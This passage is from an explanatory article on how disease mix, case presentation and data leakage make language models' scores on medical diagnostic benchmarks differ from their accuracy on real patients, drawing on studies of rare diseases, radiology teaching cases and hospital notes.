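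The over-representation of rare diseases and of classic presentations quite likely interact in exam questions, because vignettes of rare diseases tend to be the most classic. A model's accuracy may therefore fall more on rare diseases than on common ones when it moves to real patients. The benchmark would then include too many cases of the diseases on which it most overstates accuracy.

Which version to use depends on the question. The top row of the table is for a benchmark maker who wants to know what the score would be if the same cases had the clinic's disease shares. That score is 70.5%, so matching the shares (a later section explains how) would remove 4 of the 15 points. Calculating this mix part also requires no accuracy figures from the clinic, which are usually the hardest to get. The second row is for estimating how the model would do with real patients if the clinic began to receive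 the same share of rare cases as the benchmark. Kitagawa's average is a fair compromise if neither set is a natural baseline, but it doesn't answer either question.

Dividing a gap among more than two causes has the same ambiguity. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between benchmarks and real use to several assumptions. They note that each one's contribution can depend on the order in which the assumptions are dropped, so they treat the results as a rough ranking of causes.

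The split also requires overlap between the two sets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), whose example is an employment predictor trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, compares accuracies only over the kinds of case that occur in both places. In medicine, a disease seen in the clinic but missing from the benchmark has no pᵢ. The Massachusetts case series, for instance, leaves out tension headaches, so reweighting its cases cannot show how a model would do on them.

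Despite these difficulties, the split is worth attempting because the remedies differ. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives the example of a team whose algorithm performs much worse on heart failure patients. If the cause is a different patient mix, retraining the model may be the best fix, but if the cause is a difference in how staff document their patients, the team may need to change its procedures. Similarly, benchmark designers can change the weights if the mix part is large, but they need different cases if the within-disease part is large.

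### How large the mix part can be

A simple bound limits the mix part:

size of mix part ≤ ½ Σ |bᵢ − cᵢ| × (best accuracy on any disease − worst accuracy on any disease)

The vertical bars give the size of each difference without its sign. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the total excess of the over-represented diseases equals the total shortfall of the others, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the worst case, the whole excess is in the disease on which the model is most accurate, and the whole shortfall is in the one on which it is least accurate.

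With only two groups, the bound is exact. The share of rare-disease cases in MedR-Bench is about 40 points higher than the share of people who have a rare disease, so a model that is 10 points more accurate on rare diseases than on common ones would gain about 4 points from the extra rare cases. For those cases to explain a 20-point gap, the model's accuracies on rare and common diseases would have to differ by about 50 points. So when a model does far worse in a clinic than on a benchmark, the number of rare-disease cases is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

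Dividing cases only into rare and common hides other distortions. In the internists' recertification exam, the share of questions on high blood pressure, a common disease, was 12 points below its share of office visits. If a model got 90% of questions on high blood pressure right but only 70% of the questions that replaced them, this shortfall would lower its accuracy by 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. Using finer groups can raise the sum of absolute differences but never lower it. It also makes the bound less useful, because with one or two cases per disease, the best accuracy will be 100% and the worst 0% by luck alone.

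### Label shift

In the simplest situation, the within-disease part is zero. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) studies label shift, a change in how common each disease is while the cases of each disease look the same as before. In its example, a pneumonia detector is trained on X-rays in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the detector suddenly flags 5% of patients. If this is label shift, more people have pneumonia, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before.

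Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a fixed model gives each answer for a given true disease at the same rate in both settings. This is because the disease can affect the model's answer only through the findings, and the distribution of findings for each disease is unchanged. Accuracy on each disease therefore stays the same (pᵢ = qᵢ), and the whole gap is due to case mix under every version of the split.

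It is sensible to assume that one clinic's cases of a disease are similar from season to season. The assumption fails for teaching cases, because a benchmark's cases of a disease differ from a clinic's. One difference is how typical the cases are, since exam questions favour classic presentations and journals often do not.

Teaching cases are also more completely described. Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which members of the public used language models for medical advice. Given full descriptions written by doctors, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. With single messages in lay users' own words the figure was 83%, and it fell to 64% when the information emerged over a conversation. These drops came from how the cases reached the model rather than from a change in the diseases, so matching a benchmark's disease shares to a clinic's would not have predicted them.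 (Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers may not carry over to other settings.)

### Spectrum effects

Researchers who evaluate blood tests and scans have studied failures of the label-shift assumption for decades. They measure a test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom it detects. A diagnostic model's accuracy on the cases of one disease is its sensitivity for that disease. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, early theorists of medical reasoning, held that sensitivity depends on the nature of the disease and not on the population. This is the label-shift assumption in older terms, and it is false because most tests apply a cutoff to a continuous quantity and the disease is more severe in some populations than in others.

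Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why so many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. They found two main problems. Some investigations included too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease, and some did not keep the reading of the test independent of the final diagnosis. Either problem could make a test look better than it was.

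A narrow range of cases is easy to produce by accident. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that recruiting people with a disease separately from people without it tends to produce unusually clear-cut cases of both. A benchmark built by starting from confirmed diagnoses carries the same risk.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a simulation to show how case mix changes sensitivity. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is 7 or more. The test measures the trait with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are near the cutoff. When the trait follows a single bell curve and 20% of people have the disease, the test's sensitivity is 85%. When the sick and the healthy form two well-separated groups,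 sensitivity is 98% at the same prevalence, because fewer people are near the cutoff.

Case mix also affected measured accuracy in a study of real patients. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) covers 366 consecutive adults who had a urine test for a suspected urinary infection. Before seeing any result, doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. They thought 107 patients, who had many characteristic symptoms, were more likely than not to be infected. A dipstick test had a sensitivity of 92% in this group and 56% in the other 259 patients. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 3% to 79%, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the interval doesn't overlap with the first group's, which starts at 82%.

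Larger reviews suggest that such differences are common. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. A later, larger analysis by Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern for specificity, as well as higher sensitivity where the disease was more common.

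Leeflang and colleagues favour the explanation that prevalence and spectrum change together. A hospital clinic sees a disease more often than a general practice does, and it also sees more advanced cases. In the arithmetic above, only the disease's share changes, so the accuracy on that disease stays the same. Duplicating the pneumonia cases in a benchmark would likewise change their share without changing the model's accuracy on them, but replacing a general practice's pneumonia patients with a hospital's would probably change both.

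People often call this problem spectrum bias, but Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer that term because the variation is a real property of the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* makes the related point that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. By the same reasoning, a score of 90% on classic heart failure is a valid measure of accuracy on classic cases, and the error comes from applying it to everyone with the disease.

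In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call a change in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients a spectrum effect. It leads to spectrum bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance that the patient has the disease. For a positive result, the ratio is the chance of that result in someone with the disease divided by the chance in someone without it. If sensitivity halves from 90% to 45% and false positives halve from 10% to 5%, the ratio stays at 9 and a positive result is as informative as before. This matters for predictive value, which a later section covers, but a benchmark score that counts correct diagnoses would still fall.

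### How finely to divide the cases

Accuracy on one disease is itself a weighted average over typical and atypical cases, or mild and severe ones. *Spectrum bias*, written from a general practitioner's point of view, criticizes published test results because they are usually averages over broad populations, while doctors need the figure for patients like the one they are treating. If benchmark makers scored typical and atypical heart failure separately, part of the apparent within-disease difference would become a difference in mix. Any difference caused by incomplete case descriptions would still count as within-disease, however finely the patients were sorted.

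The choice of groups can reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton reproduce an 1882 table by the Danish statistician Westergaard on the deaths of 341 doctors. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, 301 would have died, which suggests that medicine was an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in towns, where death rates were higher. With separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number was 392, which suggests that doctors were relatively healthy.

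Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the result stops changing. Few benchmarks are large enough for that. Sorting MedQA's 1,273 English test questions into the 186 categories that ABIM's researchers used, and then into typical and atypical presentations, would leave an average of 3.4 questions per group, which is far too few to estimate accuracy.

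## Do models do better or worse on rare diseases?

Language models are usually less accurate on rare diseases than on common ones, and least accurate on the rarest. A benchmark full of rare diseases therefore usually understates how accurate a model would be on a more ordinary mix. But few studies compare rare and common diseases directly, and accuracy can depend more on how researchers describe the cases and ask the question than on how rare the disease is.

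### A common lung disease and a rare cartilage disease

The most direct comparison covers only two diseases. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis (RP), a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage and affects several organs. The cases came from a Chinese database of peer-reviewed case reports, and the researchers rewrote them in language closer to a patient's own. Each model gave three possible diagnoses based on the medical history, then a final diagnosis after receiving further results. The table shows how often each model's first choice and final diagnosis were correct.

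| Model | COPD, first choice | COPD, final | RP, first choice | RP, final | Final premium (RP − COPD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% | −11 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% | −21 points |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% | −54 points |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% | −68 points |

All four premiums are negative, but they vary a lot. Doubao's final gap is three cases out of 28, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek and Kimi tie on COPD, but DeepSeek leads by 46 points on RP, so its overall lead would depend on the mix of the two diseases in the test.

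Two diseases cannot represent all common and all rare ones. The researchers chose RP partly because diagnosing it means combining signs from several organs, so it is harder to diagnose than COPD for reasons other than rarity. The COPD scores may also overstate how well the models recognize COPD, because the test included no patients with other lung diseases that resemble it. A model that diagnosed COPD in everyone with long-standing breathlessness would have done very well.

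### From rare to very rare

A much larger study, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), compares diseases that affect at least 1 person in 100,000 with rarer ones, which it calls ultra-rare. Its 2,000 cases come from the Phenopacket Store, a collection of published cases of genetic disease that curators have reduced to standard lists of findings, such as seizures or short stature. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which a system ranked the correct diagnosis first.

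| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program (not a language model) | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Even the two DeepSeek-V4 models, from 2026, are less than half as accurate on ultra-rare diseases as on the less rare ones. The benefit of reasoning is smaller than it looks, because with reasoning on, V4-Pro returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the missing ones were harder. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points.

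Llama-3.1-8B was the best of eight small open models on ultra-rare diseases. The small models are much less accurate on these diseases than on less rare ones, partly because diseases with many cases in the collection count for more. If every disease counts equally, accuracy is still about two to six times as high on the less rare group as on the ultra-rare group.

Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, is as accurate as the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the less rare diseases, but V4-Flash is almost four times as accurate on ultra-rare ones. A benchmark without ultra-rare diseases would have shown no difference between the two.

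Comparisons between whole benchmarks also show lower accuracy on rarer diseases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies, with 39,529 cases in total. The average top-1 accuracy was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%), but single results ranged from 19.3% to 82%, and almost none of this variation was due to chance.

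Some of the variation in accuracy reflects differences between systems. Those that added a literature search, several rounds of reasoning or special training averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. The choice of benchmark made a bigger difference. Average accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench, which combines cases from several public sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up 29.3% of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store. On a Chinese dataset where such diseases make up only 1.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached 64.5%.

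Nguyen and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because they decided on it after their planned analyses failed to explain the variation. The Phenopacket Store average is based on only two results, and they could match only about half of its diseases to Orphanet's prevalence data. Rarity cannot fully explain the differences in scores. MAC Medline, a set of recent case reports, has almost the same proportion of these very rare diseases as RareBench (30.1%), yet language models alone scored 16% to 20% on it and up to 46% on RareBench.

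The review covers only rare diseases, so it cannot show whether models do better or worse on them than on common diseases. Its average also mostly reflects older models, since 11 of the 19 results come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

### Two very different scores for GPT-4o

GPT-4o got 87.9% of uncommon cases right in one study and 19.9% of rare ones in another. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers presented the cases.

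The higher score is from *CUPCase*, for which Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) collected 3,562 reports published in the *Journal of Medical Case Reports* between 2012 and 2020. They removed the diagnosis from each report and offered it as one of four options. For the wrong options, they used a program to find official diagnosis names similar in meaning to the right answer, with sometimes odd results. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes skin cancers, one wrong option is an adhesion inside the right eye, which a model can dismiss without recognising Gorlin syndrome.

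GPT-4o still scored 76.8% with only the first fifth of each case's text. Perets and colleagues see this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis, but the wrong options may also have been easy to eliminate. They also asked for free-text diagnoses but scored them by similarity to the right answer, which does not show how many were correct.

CUPCase is sometimes not well suited to questions about rarity, because it mixes rare diseases with unusual presentations of common ones and unexpected responses to treatment. It has no separate scores for these groups.

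The lower score comes from open questions. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,917 cases of 360 genetic diseases from the Phenopacket Store, with an average of 14 findings per patient. GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English, and in its top ten in 31.2%. Meditron3-70B, a model with extra medical training, ranked it first in 15.4%.

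GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy stayed between 16.9% and 20.6% when the test was repeated in nine other languages. Czech accounts for about 1% of web pages and English for 43%, so the amount of text in the language of the question seems to matter little. The total amount of text about a disease could still matter, because a model may be able to answer in Czech using what it learned in English.

A later OpenAI model, o1-preview, did only slightly better on a similar set. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases. That result comes from *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that language models still trailed older software built for diagnosing rare diseases.

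### Rare diseases in a hospital's records

All these cases were published or curated. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for rare diseases among 1,000 patients sampled from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. They searched the doctors' notes because more than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct equivalent in the diagnosis codes that hospitals record. A program based on language models found possible rare diseases in 223 patients. Four medical students checked each one, and the researchers kept those on which at least three agreed. That left 145 patients, with 192 diagnoses of 120 different rare diseases.

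About one in seven of the sampled patients (14.5%) had a confirmed rare disease, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the 3.5% to 5.9% estimated for the general population. The true excess is probably smaller, because Orphanet's catalogue includes rare cancers and infections, which the population estimate leaves out. Still, a large referral hospital attracts patients with unusual illnesses. MedR-Bench's 45% share of rare-disease cases would be about three times too high for a benchmark meant to represent this hospital, and much further above the share in the general population.

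Even 14.5% is not the share of encounters that were for a rare disease, because the notes of a patient who came to hospital with a broken hip would still mention a rare disease they had.

The researchers then extracted each patient's findings from the discharge summary and asked five open models to list the ten most likely rare diseases. The table shows how many of the diagnoses each model found.

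| Model | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 22.6% |

The best model therefore missed about 60% of the rare diseases, and the worst missed 77%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

The task also differed from ordinary diagnosis. Patients had an average of 128 findings each, many of them presumably unrelated to the rare disease. A doctor normally tries to explain a particular complaint, not guess a long-standing condition from everything in the file. The researchers didn't ask the models to find common diseases from the same lists, so the low scores show that the task was hard, but not that rarity made it harder.

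### Why rare cases could be harder or easier

The simplest reason to expect lower accuracy on rare diseases is that models have less text about them to learn from. The DeepSeek results fit this explanation, since V4-Flash beat the small models mainly on ultra-rare diseases, and a larger model can retain more obscure facts. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a specially trained model, MINT, that got 47.6% of cases right when the disease had appeared in its training set and 7.0% when it had not.

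If missing knowledge is the problem, supplying it should help. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions on diagnosis, tests and treatment from little-cited case reports. They changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses so that the questions differed from the published cases. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly by itself and up to 82% with relevant articles to consult, so it could evidently use much of the information it lacked. However, the collection of articles included the original reports, which makes the gain less surprising, and similar help might also raise scores on common diseases.

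To test more directly whether sparse text causes the gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text. The gap hardly changed, which is evidence against sparse text as the cause, but they had too few matched pairs to rule it out.

Their profile-matching program offers another test. It compares a patient's findings with a curated description of each disease, so it does not depend on how much has been written about the disease. Its accuracy fell by only 6 points on the ultra-rare group, which suggests that those patients' findings are not much less informative than other patients'. But some of the descriptions come from the same publications as the cases. A stricter correction for this overlap cuts the program's ultra-rare accuracy from 25.6% to 5.2%, which makes the comparison much weaker.

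Even a perfect diagnostician would miss some rare diseases, because it is sound to prefer the common disease when the findings fit a common and a rare one equally well. In 9 of the 61 errors that Wang and colleagues identified in the RP cases, a model noticed signs of a rare disease but preferred a common one. They classify this as a bias, and it may have been one in those cases.

This cannot explain all the low scores. Chimirri and colleagues told the models that every patient had a genetic disease, and Eiz AlDin and colleagues asked only for rare diseases. Both instructions ruled out the common alternatives, but accuracy was still poor.

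Other effects make published rare cases easier to diagnose. Many rare diseases have distinctive signs, and journals tend to publish patients who show them. In MIMIC-RD, patients whose disease a model listed in its top ten shared many findings with Orphanet's description of the disease. Patients whose disease it missed usually shared at least one finding, but fewer overall. A benchmark of textbook cases would leave out many of these less typical patients.

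Published cases also tend to include all the important test results. In the COPD and RP study, the extra results raised accuracy across the four models from 21% to 51% on RP, but only from 88% to 89% on COPD. The gap between the diseases shrank from 66 points to 38. A benchmark that supplies complete case descriptions may therefore hide much of a model's weakness on rare diseases at a first consultation.

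The last possible explanation is that the cases were in the model's training data. Nguyen and colleagues judged this a risk for 18 of their 19 results. The exception used MAC Medline, whose cases were published after 2022, and its low scores are consistent with prior exposure inflating the others. But MAC Medline also has 301 diseases with one case each, which may make it harder. Prior exposure does not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Chimirri and colleagues think that GPT-4o's training data probably included some of their source reports, yet it got four-fifths of the cases wrong. Turning each report into a list of findings may have made the reports hard to recognise.

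These effects can all operate at once. A rare disease may be harder than a common one when both are described equally well, while a well-written report of a rare disease is easier than a vague routine case of a common one. Separating the effects requires cases of rare and common diseases from the same source, as in RadM-Bench. The next section gives its rare-disease premium.

### Results for the newest models

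The mix of diseases in exam questions now hardly affects the best models' scores. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) expanded the 2023 Spanish rheumatology question set and ran new models on it in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of the 172 questions correctly, missing only an old one about preventing hip fractures, whose official answer may be out of date. Because a model this accurate gets nearly every question right whatever the disease, replacing vasculitis questions with ones on gout would hardly change its score.

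The models still differ on harder cases. The same researchers tested them on 52 case descriptions from a set drawn mostly from published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. GPT-6 Sol chose the right diagnosis in 76.9% of the cases. Jev 1.13, a faster and cheaper model that can only choose among fixed options, fell from 91.9% on the English-language exam questions to 50.0% on these cases.

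Rarity is only one possible reason for these drops. The case descriptions also had more answer options, up to 18 compared with four or five on the exam, and many were close alternatives. Still, the choice of test greatly affects the comparison between the two models. GPT-6 Sol leads Jev by about 8 points on the exam and 27 on the case descriptions.

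## What happens when the same models face teaching cases and routine cases?

Models' scores often change a lot between teaching cases and routine ones, and the share of rare diseases usually explains only part of the change. The fullest comparison comes from RadM-Bench, the radiology benchmark in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Ten models diagnosed 360 teaching cases from Eurorad, 45.6% of them rare diseases, and 360 routine cases from a large Chinese teaching hospital, 8.6% of them rare. Both sets give nine subspecialties equal weight, so differences in subspecialty mix cannot affect the comparison.

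For each case, each model listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and two radiologists graded the lists without knowing which model had produced them. A diagnosis earned 1 point for the right kind of disease (such as angioedema, a type of swelling), 2 points if it also gave either the organ or the cause, and 3 if it gave both. The first diagnosis kept all its points, the second kept 80%, and so on down to 20% for the fifth. The case score was the highest of the five results. No model averaged 1.5 or more out of 3 on either set. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

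### Rare and common diseases in RadM-Bench

Given only the clinical history, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking averaged 0.62 on rare diseases and 0.43 on common ones. In the routine cases, seven of the ten models scored higher on common diseases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking averaged 0.32 on rare diseases and 0.56 on common ones.

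When the models also saw images chosen by a radiologist, all ten scored higher on rare diseases than on other diseases in the teaching cases, and five did so in the routine cases. Three of those five, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had scored slightly higher on rare diseases even without images. The other two were Gemini models.

Models' higher scores on teaching cases contrast with the previous section's results, in which models were usually less accurate on rarer diseases. The RadM-Bench paper suggests that Eurorad's rare diseases are classic, well-documented ones. The scoring may also contribute, because the name of a rare syndrome can imply both an organ and a cause, which earns full marks, whereas "pneumonia" gives the organ but not the cause.

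The reversal on routine cases is less certain because only 31 of those cases are rare. If scores on them vary about as much as o3's routine scores do overall, each average has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the −0.24 above. All ten models also diagnosed the same 31 cases, so the seven reversals are not independent.

The models' ranking also changed. The table shows average scores with images for the six larger models that have results available on both sets.

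| Model | Teaching cases | Routine cases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.93 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.48 | 0.75 | +0.27 |

o3 scored clearly highest on the teaching cases, but on the routine cases all six models were within 0.11 points of each other, and the confidence intervals of o3 (0.69 to 0.90) and InternVL3-78B (0.66 to 0.85) largely overlap. The RadM-Bench paper says that all four proprietary models (the first four in the table) did worse on the routine cases, but Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.82 on both sets. The two models that did better on the routine cases are Chinese and openly available, and their smaller versions roughly doubled their scores.

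### How much of o3's drop comes from rare diseases

The method from the section on accuracy figures can split o3's drop into a part due to case mix and a part within diseases. RadM-Bench reports no such split, but its average scores for rare and common diseases are enough to calculate one. The table shows what o3 would score, with images, at each set's share of rare diseases.

| | 45.6% rare diseases | 8.6% rare diseases |
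|---|---|---|
| Using scores on teaching cases (1.26 rare, 1.04 common) | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Using scores on routine cases (1.15 rare, 0.76 common) | 0.94 | 0.79 |

o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine cases, a drop of 0.35 points. If the teaching cases had the hospital's share of rare diseases, the score on them would fall to 1.06, so the mix accounts for about 0.08 points of the drop. The other 0.27 points come from lower scores within the rare and common disease groups, mainly on common diseases. Using the routine scores as the basis instead gives 0.14 points for the mix and 0.20 for the rest, so the mix explains less than half of the drop on both calculations.

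The sampling error is large, however. The confidence interval for o3's score on teaching cases suggests that its 0.22-point advantage on those cases has a margin of error of about 0.26. Case mix could therefore explain anywhere from none of the drop to about half of it (0.18 points).

How much of the change the case mix explains also differs between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, which had a much smaller drop, the mix accounts for about half of the drop using the teaching scores and more than all of it using the routine scores. InternVL3-78B scored higher on rare diseases than on others among the teaching cases, so the smaller share of rare diseases in the routine cases should have lowered its score. Its score instead rose by 0.27, so something other than the share of rare diseases must have caused the rise.

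The effect of a change in case mix can also go unnoticed when other differences offset it. Given only the history, o3 scored higher on the routine cases (0.59) than on the teaching cases (0.48). If the teaching cases had included the same share of rare diseases as the hospital's, o3 would have scored 0.39 on them. The difference in mix therefore lowered the routine score by about 0.09 points, while other differences raised it by about 0.20.

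These calculations cover only the split between rare and common diseases, so the 0.27 points include the effect of any other difference in disease mix, such as a larger share of brain tumours among the common teaching cases.

### Other differences between the two sets

The images probably explain some of the 0.27-point difference. Adding them raised o3's score by 0.66 points on the teaching cases but by only 0.20 on the routine ones. Half of the teaching cases have six or more images, while half of the routine cases have two or fewer. The routine histories are about twice as long, with a median of 76 words against 39, which may be why o3 did better on routine cases when it had only the history.

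Even the routine cases were easier than a radiologist's real work, because someone had already picked out the informative images. RadM-Bench also tested the models on whole scans, shown as video or as a series of frames. When given every frame, all eight models that could process the scans scored lower than they had with the selected images. o3 fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking from 0.79 to 0.54. Case mix cannot explain these drops, because the patients were the same.

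The models may also have seen the teaching cases during training, because Eurorad has published cases online since 1999. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), one pathology model was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on questions whose cases had leaked into its training data than on questions without leaked cases. According to the paper, comparing scores between benchmarks mixes up the effects of leakage and difficulty, and comparing teaching cases with routine ones has the same problem.

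RadM-Bench did not test for memorisation. If o3 had memorised the text of the teaching cases, it would probably have done well on them from the history alone, but it did worse on them than on the routine cases. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a 39-word history may be too short to trigger recall, and an image might trigger it. *CaseScope* (2026), a pathology benchmark, searched 228,899 public images for near-duplicates of its test images and found none, although the search would miss an image that appears only as part of a larger figure. For Eurorad, a more direct test would compare a model's performance on cases published before and after its training data ends.

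RadM-Bench tested only one of these differences, language. It used a language model to translate the Chinese histories into English and ran all ten models again. All ten scores fell, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. o3's score from the history alone fell from 0.59 to 0.40. If Chinese text had been holding the models back, their scores should have risen.

This is good evidence that the models don't score lower simply because the text is in Chinese. But the translation probably lost information, as RadM-Bench acknowledges, so the English scores don't show how the models would do on histories that doctors had written in English. Translating the teaching cases into Chinese as well would have helped to show how much translation itself lowers scores. The published scores are also for the history alone, whereas o3's 0.35-point drop occurred with images. Translation also cannot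 remove differences between the countries, such as which patients get a scan and what doctors write down.

The translation test also suggests that the Chinese models' improvement on the routine cases did not come from a better command of Chinese. If it had, InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B would probably have lost more in translation than o3, but they lost about as much (0.16 and 0.18 points). RadM-Bench cannot rule out that these models had trained on similar records from the region.

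The two sets also use different lists of rare diseases. The Chinese list for the routine cases has 207 diseases, far fewer than the American list for the teaching cases, so some of the "common" routine cases might count as rare by the American standard. If the rare share of routine cases were 20% instead of 8.6%, the first estimate of the part due to case mix would shrink from 0.08 points to about 0.06. A stricter comparison would use one list for both sets.

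### From exam questions to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tried out their proposed comparison of exam questions with real patients, which comes closer to holding the diseases constant. They took each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched it to ten notes from a large academic hospital in which a doctor had recorded that answer in the assessment and plan. Because every question has ten notes, the hospital set keeps roughly the exam's mix of diseases rather than the hospital's. Any large drop in accuracy must have a cause other than disease mix.

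The last column of the table shows how often a model was right on the notes that matched questions it had answered correctly.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Notes matching correctly answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
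| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

All seven models did worse on the notes than on MedQA, by 6 to 43 percentage points. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero, and Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA but first on the notes. (Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 leads on MedQA, but their own figures put PMY MedLlama ahead.) A correct answer to a question did little to predict a model's accuracy on the matching notes, which was only 1 to 14 points above its average on all notes.

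Part of the drop comes from the format. MedQA offers a short list of answers, while the notes do not, and the models' MedQA scores fell when Alaa and colleagues added more options. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the notes, so its 28% partly measures non-response. The exam questions are also only loosely matched to the notes. A plan that mentions a drug may only be continuing an old prescription, which is a different problem from choosing that drug for a new patient. Alaa and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say doctors should help define what makes an exam question and a real case similar. The results are therefore better evidence that exam scores can fail to carry over to real cases than of how large the drop is.

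Whether a case is real or invented does not reliably predict its difficulty either. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge how urgently someone needs care. Models averaged 59.6% accuracy on one set of vignettes written by doctors, 61.1% on real patients' Reddit posts, and 72.2% on another set of doctors' vignettes. They scored highest, 79.4%, on a set of health messages in which emergencies predominate. *AcuityBench* attributes this high score partly to case mix, because models classify emergencies relatively well.

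### Common diseases in an emergency department

Models can also do badly on routine cases when the test set contains no rare diseases. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models on 2,400 patients who came to a Boston hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain. According to *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which uses the same cases, 957 had appendicitis, 648 an inflamed gallbladder, 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis, an inflammation of the large bowel. One of the researchers explains in *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* that they chose these four diseases because they share a complaint and telling them apart requires combining the history, examination, laboratory tests and scans.

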